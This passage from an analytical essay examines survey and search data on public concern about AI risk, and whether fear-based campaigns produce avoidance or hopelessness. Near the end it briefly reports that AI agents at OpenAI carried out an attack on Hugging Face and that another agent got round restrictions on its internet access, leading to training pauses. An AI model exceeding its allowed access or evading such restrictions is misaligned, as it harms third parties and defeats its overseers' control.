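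Opponents also claim that the campaigns work too well. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The timing counts against his explanation, since concern in Pew's surveys had reached its present level by August 2023, well before anyone was training creators in Berkeley. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, blamed inflammatory rhetoric. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about MIRI's book. One such case can't show that the book caused the attack. But campaigners find action the hardest outcome to produce, and the case is a reminder that people who do act may not do what campaigners asked.

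### What people searched for

Search data show what people want to know without a pollster's prompting. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the first international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a young man, Adam Raine.

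This supports the view that a recognisable tragedy can turn attention towards policy in a way that extinction warnings haven't, but the comparison is imperfect. "AI extinction" is a specialist's phrase, and a worried person might type "will AI kill us" instead. Search services also commonly report interest relative to the busiest moment on the chart, so "near zero" may mean only that searches were few compared with the August peak. People also search for regulation when a lawsuit or a bill is in the news, whether or not they feel strongly about it. Finally, low search interest in extinction could mean either that people are avoiding the subject or that they don't care about it.

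### Looking away and giving up

If frightening stories had driven many people into fear control, some should say they feel overwhelmed, others should be hearing less about AI, and many should think nothing can be done. The polls offer weak evidence on each of these predictions.

YouGov asks people to pick all the words that describe how they feel about advances in AI. In the 2026 survey, 23 per cent chose "scared", 14 per cent "overwhelmed" and 11 per cent "indifferent". More people chose "cautious" (54 per cent) and "concerned" (47 per cent), the same shares as in YouGov (2025), which had 1,132 respondents. "Skeptical" fell from 44 to 38 per cent. People who defensively deny the danger might well call themselves sceptical or indifferent, so these answers can't firmly establish how common avoidance could be, but they show no increase in it.

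People also do not seem to be paying less attention to AI. Between the two rounds of the Annenberg survey, the share who had heard little or nothing about it went from 22 to 24 per cent, well within the margin of error. Of those interviewed in the spring, 93 per cent answered again in the summer, though they may not have known beforehand that the questions would be about AI.

In the YouGov survey of late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. This suggests that fear does not mainly make people stop learning about AI, because the most worried would then be expected to know less about it than others. They may still avoid particular articles.

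Hopelessness about government is easier to find. In a poll from early 2026, 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that Fox News says has been largely steady since 2023. Under the EPPM, people who doubt the remedy should turn away from the threat. Yet 77 per cent of voters in Fox's later poll called regulation urgent. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 40 per cent would have called regulation urgent while doubting the government's ability to do it properly (63 + 77 − 100).

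The AIMS supplement helps explain this. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' trust in governments averaged only 3.09, but their belief that governments have the power to enforce rules on AI development averaged 4.79. People can doubt that politicians will regulate AI well without believing that AI is unstoppable. This distrust may still reduce action more than it reduces support.

### Too much at once

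The surveys described here all ended before several major public developments in AI risk. OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July 2026, a day after Annenberg's last interviews. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause after another of its agents got round restrictions on its internet access. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman publicly agreed with its central point.

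If concern about extinction is ten points higher by the end of the year, the poll results won't show how much of the rise came from campaigners' films and videos and how much came from events, though campaigners will be tempted to credit their own work. A person interviewed in the autumn may have heard about a real break-in, a company halting its own work, and two chief executives asking to slow down, all within ten weeks. She may also have watched a sponsored video that opened with the break-in. The events make the campaigners' stories more believable, and the stories influence how people interpret the events.

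Researchers can sometimes isolate the effect of one event that falls in the middle of a survey by comparing people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. The method works only if the event is sudden and many people are interviewed on the days around it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, when only three days of Annenberg's survey remained. The method doesn't suit a film that opens after months of trailers or a campaign that adds a few videos each week, because neither arrives suddenly.
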